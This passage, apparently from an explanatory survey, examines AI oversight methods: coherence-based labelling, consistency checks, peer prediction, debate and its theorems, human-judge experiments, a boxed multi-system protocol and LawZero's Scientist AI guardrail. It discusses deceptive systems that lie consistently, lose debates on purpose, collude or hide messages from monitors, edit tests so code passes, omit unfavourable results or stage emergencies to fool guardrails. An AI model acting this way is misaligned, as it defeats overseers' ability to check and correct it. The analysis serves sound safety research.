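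4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
5. When the search ends, train the model on the labels it has produced.

The table compares the accuracy of Llama models after different kinds of training. The labels for the assistant answers came from ordinary annotators, one for each example. The labels for the other tasks were the benchmark's correct answers.

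| Task | Trained on supplied labels | Internal coherence | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a solution to a maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is an answer about a common misconception true? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which of two assistant answers is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | Not reported |

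At first the researchers doubted the results, which seemed too good to be true. They reran the method from a file without labels, and one of them repeated the work on another model with separate code.

The blog task matters most for the problem of human limits, because the model was much better at it than people, whose accuracy was about 60%. Examples labelled by people limited the model's accuracy, while its own coherent labels worked as well as the correct ones. This shows that a method without human labels can draw out knowledge that a model's overseers don't have. But researchers could check the result only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

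Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model graded the answers, so the result depends on which answers that model scores highly.

The method works only if the concept is already salient, meaning that the model readily connects it with the task. To demonstrate this, the researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. When they asked the model which of two poems was better, its labels matched this preference no more often than chance. Nothing led the model to connect good poetry with the sun, and making its labels coherent could not create that connection.

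*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation that treats coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours. It concludes that the method succeeds when the model's expectations before the search approximate the process that generated the data well. The information comes from pretraining, and the search makes it usable. On this account, if a model had a coherent but false picture of a subject, the search would make its answers fit that picture better.

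A safety method would work only if "true" were more salient than "what people would call true". Where people judge correctly, both concepts give the same labels, so high accuracy can't show which one the method has found. The questions about common misconceptions are somewhat reassuring, because many people would get them wrong. But better-informed people know the answers, which probably also appear in models' training text.

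A deceptive model could also distort the result, because the score is calculated from the model's own probabilities. Wen and colleagues mainly used pretrained models that had not been trained to please human raters. Wen and colleagues expect people to keep writing the principles a model should follow and checking that the model interprets them as intended.

### Catching errors in a superhuman chess program

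Consistency can also be used to test a finished system, a more modest aim than finding the truth. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) look for questions where people don't know the right answers but know how the answers must be related. If a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives a lower figure, at least one forecast is wrong, though nobody can tell which.

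Chess was a good test because programs already played far better than people. The researchers examined Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and castling is no longer possible, for example, rotating the board makes no difference to the game, so the rating should stay the same.

| Check | Positions | Rating changed by more than 0.1 | Rating changed by more than 0.5 |
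|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Play the program's own recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Exchange White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | Under 0.01% |

In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put the chance at zero, because White could now go for checkmate. A novice could tell from these figures that something was wrong without knowing the best move.

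Serious failures were rare, but an algorithm that repeatedly modified positions to increase the disagreement found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. Letting Leela examine eight times as many continuations reduced the number of failures by a factor of only three to seven.

The language models of the time were much less consistent. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 forecast sporting records that got worse in later years, which is impossible for a record. GPT-3.5 was sometimes more likely to grant bail to a suspect who had committed more crimes. Those models are now old, so the findings are better evidence for the method than about current systems.

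Fluri and colleagues designed the checks so that every failed check reveals a real error, provided the rule is right. People have to write the rules, but they can do so without seeing the system's answers, so the system has no chance to persuade them. The checks still miss any error that leaves the answers consistent.

### Predicting what another model will report

A single model can tell a consistent false story, but that story is harder to match to the reports of other models that have independently examined the same facts. Peer prediction, a family of methods from economics and game theory, uses other participants' reports in place of the unknown truth.

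*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies it to language models, which take three roles. A source gives an answer, a target answers separately, and an expert tries to predict the target's report. The source earns a score for how much its answer improves the expert's prediction. A standard way to calculate such a score is

log₂ P(target's report, given the source's answer) − log₂ P(target's report).

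Suppose the question is whether a program is safe, and the expert first gives a 50% chance that the target will report "unsafe". After reading the source's analysis, the expert raises this to 80%, and the target does report "unsafe". The source scores log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68. If the analysis had misled the expert into lowering the estimate to 30%, the source would have scored about −0.74.

This differs from rewarding agreement. If every model always answered "safe", they would agree perfectly, but the expert could predict the target's report without the source, so the source would earn nothing. To score well, a source has to provide information specific to the case, and the facts of the case are the most obvious thing that independent reports share.

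*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* reports that the method evaluated models effectively and resisted deception, including by models stronger than their supervisor. Developers can use the resulting rankings to compare models or to train them. The method is promising because the expert only has to predict a report, not judge whether it is true.

The weak point is the assumption that the reports are independent. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their reports may predict one another because the models share a misconception, not because the reports are true. Copies of one model could also tell the same lie without communicating. If all the participants swapped "safe" and "unsafe", each report would predict the others exactly as well as before, and an expert that had learned the pattern would give the same scores.

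### The consistent liar

Suppose an overseer asks an AI system that monitors a dam for the probability that the dam will fail this year, and the system answers 0.6. Later the overseer asks for the probability that the dam won't fail this year, and the system again answers 0.6. The two probabilities should add up to 1 but add up to 1.2, so at least one is too high by at least 0.1. Someone who trusted both answers could pay 60p each for two bets, one that returns £1 if the dam fails and one that returns £1 if it doesn't, and would lose 20p either way. The overseer can detect this error without knowing anything about dams or waiting to see whether this one fails.

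Suppose another system has detected a crack and puts the probability of failure at 0.9, but aims to keep people below the dam. It reports 0.2 for failure and 0.8 for no failure. These figures add up to 1, so the system passes the check. If the overseer applied the loss from contrast-consistent search to both systems' reports, the lying system's loss would be 0.04 and the muddled system's would be 0.40, even though the muddled system's estimate of the danger is much closer to 0.9.

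More questions make lying harder. The liar must put the chance that a failure floods the valley at no more than 0.2, and its advice on repairs and insurance has to fit the same story. Still, it can reason as if it had never seen the crack, and its answers will then be as consistent as those of an honest inspector who missed it. A second system that had seen the crack and reported honestly would contradict the liar, but a copy with the same aim would not.

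Consistency can therefore expose an error but can't by itself establish honesty. An overseer could learn more from the liar's track record. If the liar gave a probability of 0.2 to each of a hundred such events and ninety of them happened, its reports would clearly be unreliable. But this check requires a hundred known outcomes, and even the first may come too late to protect the people living below the dam.

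## Debate and other checks by AI systems

In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, usually a person, and each earns a reward only for winning. A system that lies consistently can pass every check on its own answers, but lying is harder against an opponent that knows the same facts and gains by exposing the lie. The judge needs to understand only the point on which the two finally disagree, not the whole subject.

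In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train systems more capable than their overseers. Two AI systems see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. Neither has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two systems debating where someone should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The system arguing for Alaska replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would be much longer, but if both systems always pick their best reply, this line of argument is evidence about all the others they could have pursued.

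### Halving a disagreement

Suppose one AI system, the defender, has run a computation of 2^20 steps, or 1,048,576, and reports the result. A second system, the challenger, has run it too and says the result is wrong. No person could follow a million steps, but the judge can find one disputed step as follows:

1. The defender states what the computer's memory contained halfway through the disputed stretch.
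2. The challenger says whether this is correct. If it is, the error must be in the second half. If it isn't, there is already an error in the first half.
3. The two systems repeat this with the half that contains the error.

The table shows what happens if the defender's only mistake is at step 700,000.

| Round | Midpoint | Do they agree about it? | Stretch still in dispute | Steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
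| 1 | 524,288 | Yes | 524,288 to 1,048,576 | 524,288 |
| 2 | 786,432 | No | 524,288 to 786,432 | 262,144 |
| 3 | 655,360 | Yes | 655,360 to 786,432 | 131,072 |
| 4 | 720,896 | No | 655,360 to 720,896 | 65,536 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 699,999 | Yes | 699,999 to 700,000 | 1 |

The systems now agree about the memory before step 700,000 and disagree about it afterwards. The judge carries out that one step, which might be adding two numbers, and sees which system is right.

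A lying defender can't avoid this, because at least one step between a correct start and a wrong result must be wrong. A lying challenger also loses, because if every step is correct, the halving ends at a correct step whichever halves the challenger picks. A computation of a billion steps would need only 30 rounds.

### What the 2018 theorem assumes

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier checks the claims of a powerful prover it doesn't trust by asking it questions. Adi Shamir showed in 1992 that interactive proofs can settle any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.

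Irving and colleagues proved a similar result for debate. A judge without help can answer only questions it can work out quickly. With one system's help, it can also answer questions whose solutions are easy to check. If a second system can reply to the first one's claim, the judge can settle whether some claim survives every possible reply, and each further turn widens the range of questions it can answer. With enough turns, perfect play in front of a fast and reliable judge gives the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. In Go, for example, a novice can't tell which opening move is best, but can watch two excellent players finish the game and count the score.

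Debate needs two systems because the usual interactive proofs require a mathematically exact rule for checking answers, and nobody can write down human judgement as such a rule. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the main theorems about these proofs fail when a computation relies on answers from a source nobody can look inside. Competition between two systems avoids this problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) shows that a single system can still be enough for some computations, including those whose result would hold even if a small share of the human answers were wrong.

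The judge may have to read very little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a circuit with s components can carry out the calculation being debated, the judge needs to inspect at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of the debate. For a circuit with 2^20 components, that is 23 bits.

All this depends on strong assumptions, and Irving and colleagues describe the link to complexity theory as an analogy:

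- The debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power. Real training may fall well short, and a system with its own aims might lose on purpose if losing served them.
- The judge decides the final point correctly. If a system opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, the other may be unable to dislodge it.
- The judge can see the evidence that settles the dispute. Two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin.
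- The halving method needs a computation that gives the same result every time. If steps involve chance, two honest systems may report different midpoints.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The challenger in the halving example knows which half contains the error because it has run the computation itself. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses prime numbers to show what happens when the challenger doesn't know where the error is.

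The number 8,633 is not prime, because it equals 89 × 97. Suppose the defender claims that it is prime and splits this claim into two parts, that it has no factor from 2 to 50 and that it has none from 51 to 92. A challenger that knows 89 is a factor attacks the second part and wins.

Now suppose the number is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a feasible way to find them. Both systems can determine that the defender's argument is wrong somewhere, but the challenger can only guess where. If the defender splits its claim into ten parts in each of five rounds, and only one part is false in each round, the challenger's chance of guessing right every time is one in 100,000.

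Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In this case the challenger could explain the quick test to the judge. But on many questions the honest argument is also long, and a dishonest critic can say it must contain an error somewhere. Whichever side is lying, the judge sees a long argument and a critic who can't point to a flaw. The problem arose by itself in earlier experiments, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that debates may tend towards it.

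### Writing out the whole argument

The simplest remedy is to stop the defender from splitting its claim into parts it has never worked through. In doubly efficient debate, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras make the defender write out its complete argument in steps that a person could judge. The challenger points to one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. In the prime number example, the defender would have to write out a check for every possible factor, and the argument would be impossibly long.

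The method is "doubly" efficient because it saves work for both the judge and the honest debater. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that an honest system can win with a practical amount of computing, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. They give the example of a legal contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. People would read a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

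Although the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, it may still be more than people could supply. People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so one version of debate treats each judgement as a probability and estimates it by asking many times. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives explicit constants for this version. With those constants, settling one dispute would take more than 19 million answers, even for the computations least sensitive to small errors. Mathematicians often choose such constants to make a proof easy, and a practical design would probably need far fewer answers.

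The more basic drawback is that the defender has to write out the full argument. For a large change to a program, the defender would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Debate had seemed attractive because the two systems could go straight to the disputed point without writing out the rest.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

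In prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in June 2025, the defender is called the prover and again divides its claim into parts. Its opponent, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true. The prover must then choose a part whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that part until a person judges the last part.

Suppose the prover splits its false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Whichever part the prover chooses is probably true, so the estimate is wrong by only ten percentage points. If the prover splits that part in the same way, the next estimate is wrong by about one point. The prover's reward depends on the size of the errors it identifies, so it earns almost no reward. In the original form of debate, the prover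 would probably have won because neither system knew which part was false.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can compete on average with a dishonest prover, using comparable computing power. But "comparable" allows for a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. For ten parts this is about a billion, so each split must have few parts.

They also prove that an honest prover can win if it knows the answers to all the parts and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing when each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong. When ρ is low, a few errors are unlikely to change the conclusion. The paper's first version defined stability differently, which led to an error in its main theorem. Three of the current co-authors found and corrected the error.

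Suppose someone will accept a medical claim if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are sound and support it. The table compares two versions of this argument with one in which all 99 papers have to be right. In each case, the conclusion is false and the challenger checks one of the supporting papers at random.

| The defender's argument | Supporting papers that must be wrong | ρ | Chance that one random check finds an error |
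|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of the 99 papers support the claim, and a majority is enough | At least 17 | About 3.9 | At least 26% |
| 50 of the 99 papers support it, and a majority is enough | At least 1 | 50 | At least 2% |
| All 99 papers support it, and all of them have to be right | At least 1 | 99 | At least 1% |

An honest prover with only a fragile argument will lose, even if its conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method can't distinguish a true fragile argument from a false one, and rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one. They also say people should distrust any argument that depends on many imprecise judgements all being right. That rule is reasonable for scientific literature, but it would exclude much of mathematics and engineering, where one wrong step can ruin the result.

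### A simpler game and its price

Later in 2026, four of those researchers published a sequel, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues), that makes fragility part of the rules. The defender splits its claim into parts and says which are true. The challenger then calculates ρ from the structure of the argument. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the defender loses at once. Otherwise the challenger picks a part at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each part matters to the conclusion, and the debate moves on to that part. The challenger doesn't need to know which part is false.

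This strengthens the guarantee to cover every individual question, whereas the 2025 method could fail on some questions as long as it worked on average. It also guarantees that honesty is each side's best strategy, whatever the other does. In the 2025 method, the estimator's winning strategy depended on the prover's, which makes training less stable.

The challenger's chance of picking a false part is at least 1/ρ in each round, so over d rounds it is at least (1/ρ)^d. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, the challenger exposes a lie in at least one debate in 1,024 on average. Catching the lie with 95% confidence would take about 3,070 debates, each ending in one human judgement. That is far fewer than the 9.5 billion judgements needed to check every part when each claim splits into 99. With ρ = 50, however, the same confidence would require more than 900 million debates.

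Li and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgement only by asking people questions. A fundamentally better method would need to know how people reach their judgements, as if it could read the code for human judgement.

In the halving example, the number of debates needed depends heavily on what the challenger knows. Each claim has two parts that must both be true, so ρ = 2, and there are 20 rounds. A challenger that picked halves at random would need on the order of 2^20 debates, about as many as there are steps in the computation. People can therefore expect to settle a question with one small judgement only if the challenger can find the flaw. Otherwise, they need robust arguments and many judgements.

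### True statements chosen for their effect

Debate rewards a system for winning with claims that survive a challenge, but a system can often choose among many such claims. Holland and colleagues imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A system with the further goal of making the judge blame neglected maintenance can prove its case with evidence that hints at neglect. Each claim is true and the verdict is right, but the judge now also suspects neglect, which nobody debated. The system exploits a choice that the rules leave open, as did the sorting routine that hid a message in the order of people aged 40.

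Holland and colleagues analyse this mathematically in the version of doubly efficient debate with uncertain judgements. At each step the defender reports a probability, and the challenger tolerates small errors, so the defender can shift every report slightly up to signal one thing or slightly down to signal the opposite. Shifts below a certain size hardly affect its chance of winning. The information the judge could extract grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until the hidden fact is largely revealed.

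The effect is slow in this model. With the explicit constants, the theorem covers only shifts smaller than 1/2,400 and guarantees a substantial leak only in debates with millions of steps. Debaters using ordinary language have far more freedom in what to mention and how to word it, but the theorem doesn't measure that.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the challenger object to a pattern as well as to a single report. Averaging over 100 steps makes a consistent shift detectable at a tenth of the size needed to object to a single step. This gives the judge more work and protects only against consistent shifts in one direction.

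The analysis examined information in the record of a debate, and no human judges took part, so it does not show whether such hints would sway people. In the persuasion experiments, the number of checkable claims mattered more than their accuracy, which gives some reason to think the hints would.

### Experiments with judges

In the first test of debate, Irving and colleagues used a small program as the judge and had it identify handwritten digits from only six pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest system and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the judge sided with the honest one for 88.9% of the images. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name its false digit in advance. Neither system could fake a pixel, so lying was harder than it would be in a conversation.

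By 2023 researchers could use language models as debaters. Many experiments asked questions about a passage that the debaters could read and the judge could not. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is correct half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes one such study, in which judges agreed more often with more capable advisers and became less accurate as a result. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate could beat consultancy on questions about hidden passages because the debaters brought out the relevant evidence. The advantage was smaller when weak models judged stronger ones on mathematics, programming and logic.

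Two newer experiments measured human judges' accuracy before and after debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims about it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) was designed so that judges were unlikely to know the answers already.

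| Experiment | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, 2025 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, 2025 | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Unfamiliar questions, 2026 | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Unfamiliar questions, 2026 | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, while a single adviser didn't. In the COVID-19 experiment, an adviser hurt people with mainstream views most, lowering their accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. But the judges in the 2026 debates started about ten percentage points below those with a single adviser, so they had more room to improve. They also still got more than 40% of answers wrong. A further rise on related questions, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily have been due to chance.

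Results with AI judges are mixed. In the 2026 experiment, weaker models did not correct their judgements through debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* is more favourable to debate on subjects where researchers can verify the answers. It also criticises the usual comparison of debate with an adviser, because an adviser that has to defend an answer it would not have chosen is unusually weak. An adviser that chooses its own answer is a fairer comparison.

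These gains are useful for everyday oversight, but they fall far short of the theorems, in which an honest system wins almost every time. The experiments also had to use questions with known answers. In the hidden-passage tests, the judges lacked information that a quotation could supply. They might do worse if they could see all the evidence but could not follow the reasoning.

### Isolated systems that check one another

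Some proposals remove the human judge altogether. Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, imagines several systems, each more intelligent than any person, in separate "boxes". They can't communicate with people or directly with one another. They can only submit documents to a shared record:

1. A system modifies itself, with the approval of the others, until it considers itself aligned, meaning that its aims are the ones people would want it to have.
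2. It submits an argument in ordinary language that it is aligned. Monitors outside its control attach a description of its current hardware and software.
3. The other systems each say whether the argument is valid, without seeing one another's verdicts.
4. The largest group of systems that usually agree decides by majority what counts as correct. Systems gain reputation by agreeing with that majority and lose it by disagreeing.
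5. A system may leave its box if it has a high reputation and several others with high reputations have accepted its argument.

Negozio compares this to students who claim that a flat tyre made them miss an exam. The teacher separates them and asks which tyre it was. Honest students will give the same answer, while four liars who each picked one of the four tyres at random would have a 1 in 64 chance of all agreeing. He argues that, similarly, different AI systems that can't communicate will agree over a long series of verdicts only if they are reporting the truth.

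The weakness is that liars don't have to choose at random. If most people think of the same tyre first, the students may well agree without planning to. The isolated systems all want to leave their boxes, so accepting every argument is an even more obvious choice for them. If each does so independently, they will agree perfectly, become the largest consistent group and lower the reputation of any honest system that objects. In reply to a similar objection, Negozio argues that liars could not settle on the same false meaning of "aligned" because there are infinitely many, and only one true one. But liars need only one false rule that stands out, such as "accept everything". Peer prediction has the same weakness when its participants share a misconception or an aim.

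AI systems could also coordinate through hidden messages. Under the proposal, a system that reports such a message gains a large amount of reputation, and the sender is shut down. Negozio argues that if nobody detects a message, nobody has received it. However, a system could detect and understand a message but decide not to report it.

Negozio says the proposal depends on two unsolved problems: how to build such systems so they differ enough from one another, and how to contain them. The proposal has no experimental results. People would also have to judge correctly, before the process began, whether the systems were different enough and the boxes secure enough.

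### Research that no test can score

Developers can train a system to write code or formal proofs by scoring its work automatically, with tests or a proof checker. Most research has no such score. Li and colleagues describe an AI agent that carries out a whole social science project. The agent makes many choices that its instructions don't mention, such as which data to leave out. It could calculate hundreds of statistics for different groups and report only the most surprising one. Even an expert reading the finished paper might not notice.

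Automatic scores can also mislead. Li and colleagues note that systems trained to write code have edited the tests so that it always passed, and that in some cases this cheating led to dishonest behaviour on unrelated tasks.

The problem is more serious if developers ask AI systems to do research on AI safety. A deceptive system could recommend a training method that leaves its own aims intact, and support the recommendation with true results while leaving out those that count against it. A second system could challenge the recommendation in a debate, but it would have to know about the missing results or be able to repeat the work. If the second system were a copy with the same aims, it might lose the debate on purpose.

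Researchers can make such work easier to check by asking for arguments that survive a few errors. Suppose a paper concludes from five experiments that a training method is safe. If all five must be sound, then ρ = 5, and a single hidden flaw is enough to make the conclusion false. If any three would be enough, and the paper reports that all five succeeded, at least three must be flawed for the conclusion to fail. Then ρ is only 5/3, and if the conclusion is false, checking one experiment at random would find a flaw at least 60% of the time. But someone must first decide that three sound experiments would show the method is safe, and researchers can't use the debate or a test to score that decision.

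## Removing the motive to deceive, or not building the system

A system can deceive strategically only if it has a goal that someone else's false belief would serve. A system with no goals would have no reason to deceive anyone, even if it knew far more than its overseers. It would still make mistakes, but not in order to bring about a particular outcome.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a system of this kind, called Scientist AI. They think today's training methods give models goals that nobody intended. A model trained to imitate human text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and a model trained with rewards may learn to get them by cheating. LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio launched to develop Scientist AI, aims to make a system more intelligent while limiting its goals and its ability to act.

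### Explaining the data and answering questions

The 2025 design has two components. One proposes theories, written as statements about causes and effects, that could explain the available data. The other, the inference machine, answers questions with probabilities. It estimates how likely an answer is under each theory and gives more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data.

A system that only learned to continue text from the internet would learn to say what people say. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, would therefore store most text as a record of who said what. Their example is a claim by the Flat Earth Society that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The record states only that the Society made this claim in 2025, and the system has to estimate from all its evidence whether the claim is true. In the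 example of the diamond and the camera, the system would likewise treat "Would a person say the diamond is there?" and "Is the diamond there?" as different questions.

The system also learns only from data that developers fix in advance, and its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. If developers released several versions of a traffic forecaster and kept whichever proved most accurate, they might end up with one that makes traffic easier to predict by sending everyone down the same road. Under the 2026 design, developers may not choose between versions in this way.

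### Blocking a software patch

Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent by estimating the harm from each action the agent proposes. *AI Safety* (2026) mentions a software patch as an example. Suppose an agent wants to install a patch on a hospital's computers, and the hospital allows at most a 1% chance of serious harm. The guardrail considers three theories (all the numbers are invented):

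| Theory about the patch | Probability | Chance of harm if installed | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works as described | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| It breaks a rarely used function | 8% | 5% | 0.40% |
| It contains a hidden way in for attackers | 2% | 60% | 1.20% |
| All theories together | 100% | | 1.69% |

The total risk exceeds 1%, so the guardrail blocks the patch, even though most of that risk comes from a theory that is probably false. If the agent claims that the patch is safe, the guardrail treats the claim as something the agent said, not as a fact.

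The hospital could then test the patch on an isolated computer. Suppose a sound patch always passes the test, one that breaks a function passes half the time, and one with a hidden way in passes 5% of the time. If the patch passes, the probability of a hidden way in falls to about 0.1% and the total risk to 0.37%, so the guardrail allows the patch. But if an agent could build a hidden way in that always passed the test, the risk would fall only to about 1.6%, and the guardrail would still block the patch.

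As on the power grid, doing nothing can be dangerous. If the old software has a 3% chance of causing serious harm, blocking the patch is the worse choice. The guardrail in the 2026 paper therefore measures how much an output would raise the chance of harm compared with withholding it, so this patch would pass. But Bengio and colleagues assume withholding is the cautious option and say other cases need separate analysis. A deceptive agent might exploit the comparison by first creating an emergency in which almost any action looks better than none.

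People still have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk of it to accept. However, the 2025 design would allow for several interpretations of a vague rule, as Bengio's earlier harm bounds over many models do.

### What LawZero has built

Bengio announced LawZero on 3 June 2025, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that LawZero started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers.

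By late 2026, LawZero had published far more theory than test results. The July 2026 paper sets requirements for turning raw text into records of who said what, but it doesn't provide a finished algorithm or test a trained system. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that it would use computing resources donated by Nvidia to train and evaluate core components at scale.

In late November, LawZero's research page listed two papers on the Scientist AI concept and one experiment, which used existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's activations while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence was affected. The models often answered perfectly. Some could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers have used during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model might be able to recognise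 that it is being trained. The experiment is relevant to detecting deception, but it did not test Scientist AI.

LawZero's immediate aim is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models, according to The Logic. Yoshua Bengio told CBS News that LawZero had switched to goals that could have an impact sooner because AI was advancing faster than he had expected. It now wants to demonstrate a way of training AI that does not make systems almost certain to cheat and try to hide it.

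### Goals that nobody put there

A system trained only to predict might still develop an internal process that pursues its own goals. Critics worry about this because a network has to represent scheming to predict what a schemer will do.

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues reply that their training method works against this. A theory with a hidden agenda takes more bits to describe, and each extra bit halves its initial probability, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely. Plotting would also use computing power that the network needs for accurate predictions. And the system keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long-term plan harder to carry out.

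The 2026 paper adds a theorem. It compares possible predictors that do about equally well in training, and calls a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the odds of harm beyond a set limit. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any such group before training, and C the most that training can multiply that share. Then

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

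If one in a billion predictors were dangerous and training made dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability of getting one would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users before serious harm occurred. If each mistake were made by 1% of predictors, and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000. They call this an illustration and point out that the theorem does not assume independence.

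But the assumption most in doubt is that the mistakes are independent, because a single hidden goal could cause all 10,000. Bengio and colleagues reply that, whatever the cause, the mistakes would have to form a rare pattern that no training signal would favour. This is a good reason to expect C to be smaller than in a system rewarded for results. The theorem follows by simple algebra if R and C are small, but nobody can calculate either directly.

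### Forecasts that change what happens

A predictor can influence the world through its forecasts alone, because people act on them. Suppose a regulator publishes a predictor's estimate of the chance that a bank will fail. If the estimate is 5%, customers leave their money in the bank, and it has a 5% chance of failing. If the estimate is 90%, they rush to withdraw it, and the bank's chance of failing becomes 90%. Either estimate would be accurate once published, so a predictor that chose between them would largely determine whether the bank fails.

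One remedy in the 2025 paper is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer, so the system doesn't have to account for how its forecast might affect the outcome. If the system considers the situation in the question impossible, the conditional probability becomes zero divided by zero and any answer fits. The guardrail should reject such questions, because a system with a hidden agenda could choose the answer that serves it.

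In the 2026 design, ordinary program code around the predictor chooses between forecasts that would each come true. The code must follow written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, which here would probably be 5%. The choice still steers events, but people can see who made the rule. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests working with a range of harm estimates instead of a single figure. Its guardrail uses the upper end of the range to decide whether to go ahead, hold back or refer the decision elsewhere.

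### Turning a predictor into an agent

Anyone with unrestricted access to a good predictor could turn it into an agent. They could ask it which action would most likely achieve their goal, carry out that action, report what happened and ask again. A short program could repeat these steps without a person involved.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the danger and say that addressing it will require guardrails, secure computers and laws. The 2026 paper leaves deliberate misuse outside its argument. Thieves who copied the whole system could remove the guardrail, so a powerful Scientist AI would need as much protection as any other dangerous model. Still, the goal would come from a person, who could be investigated and prosecuted, rather than from an unknown process inside the network.

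### Competition from ordinary agents

Companies want AI that can do a person's job, and a system that only answers questions may lose out to one that acts. TIME reports that executives such as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind justify building highly capable AI by pointing to its potential to cure diseases or solve climate change.

Bengio replies that an AI doesn't need to be an agent to help scientists choose experiments. If two theories of a disease are equally plausible, the most useful experiment is one whose result they predict differently. Scientist AI could find such experiments, people could run them, and the results would become new data. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the only objective of the system's central component is to model the world accurately. LawZero therefore sees no trade-off between accuracy and safety.

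This reply is stronger for research than for most commercial uses. A company that wants AI to negotiate with suppliers or run a warehouse needs an agent that can act, so Scientist AI would be an extra cost. That cost could be large. Bengio told The Guardian, as quoted by TRT World, that a guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors. He plans to demonstrate the method on a smaller scale, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a full-sized version.

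### Checking that a system has no goals

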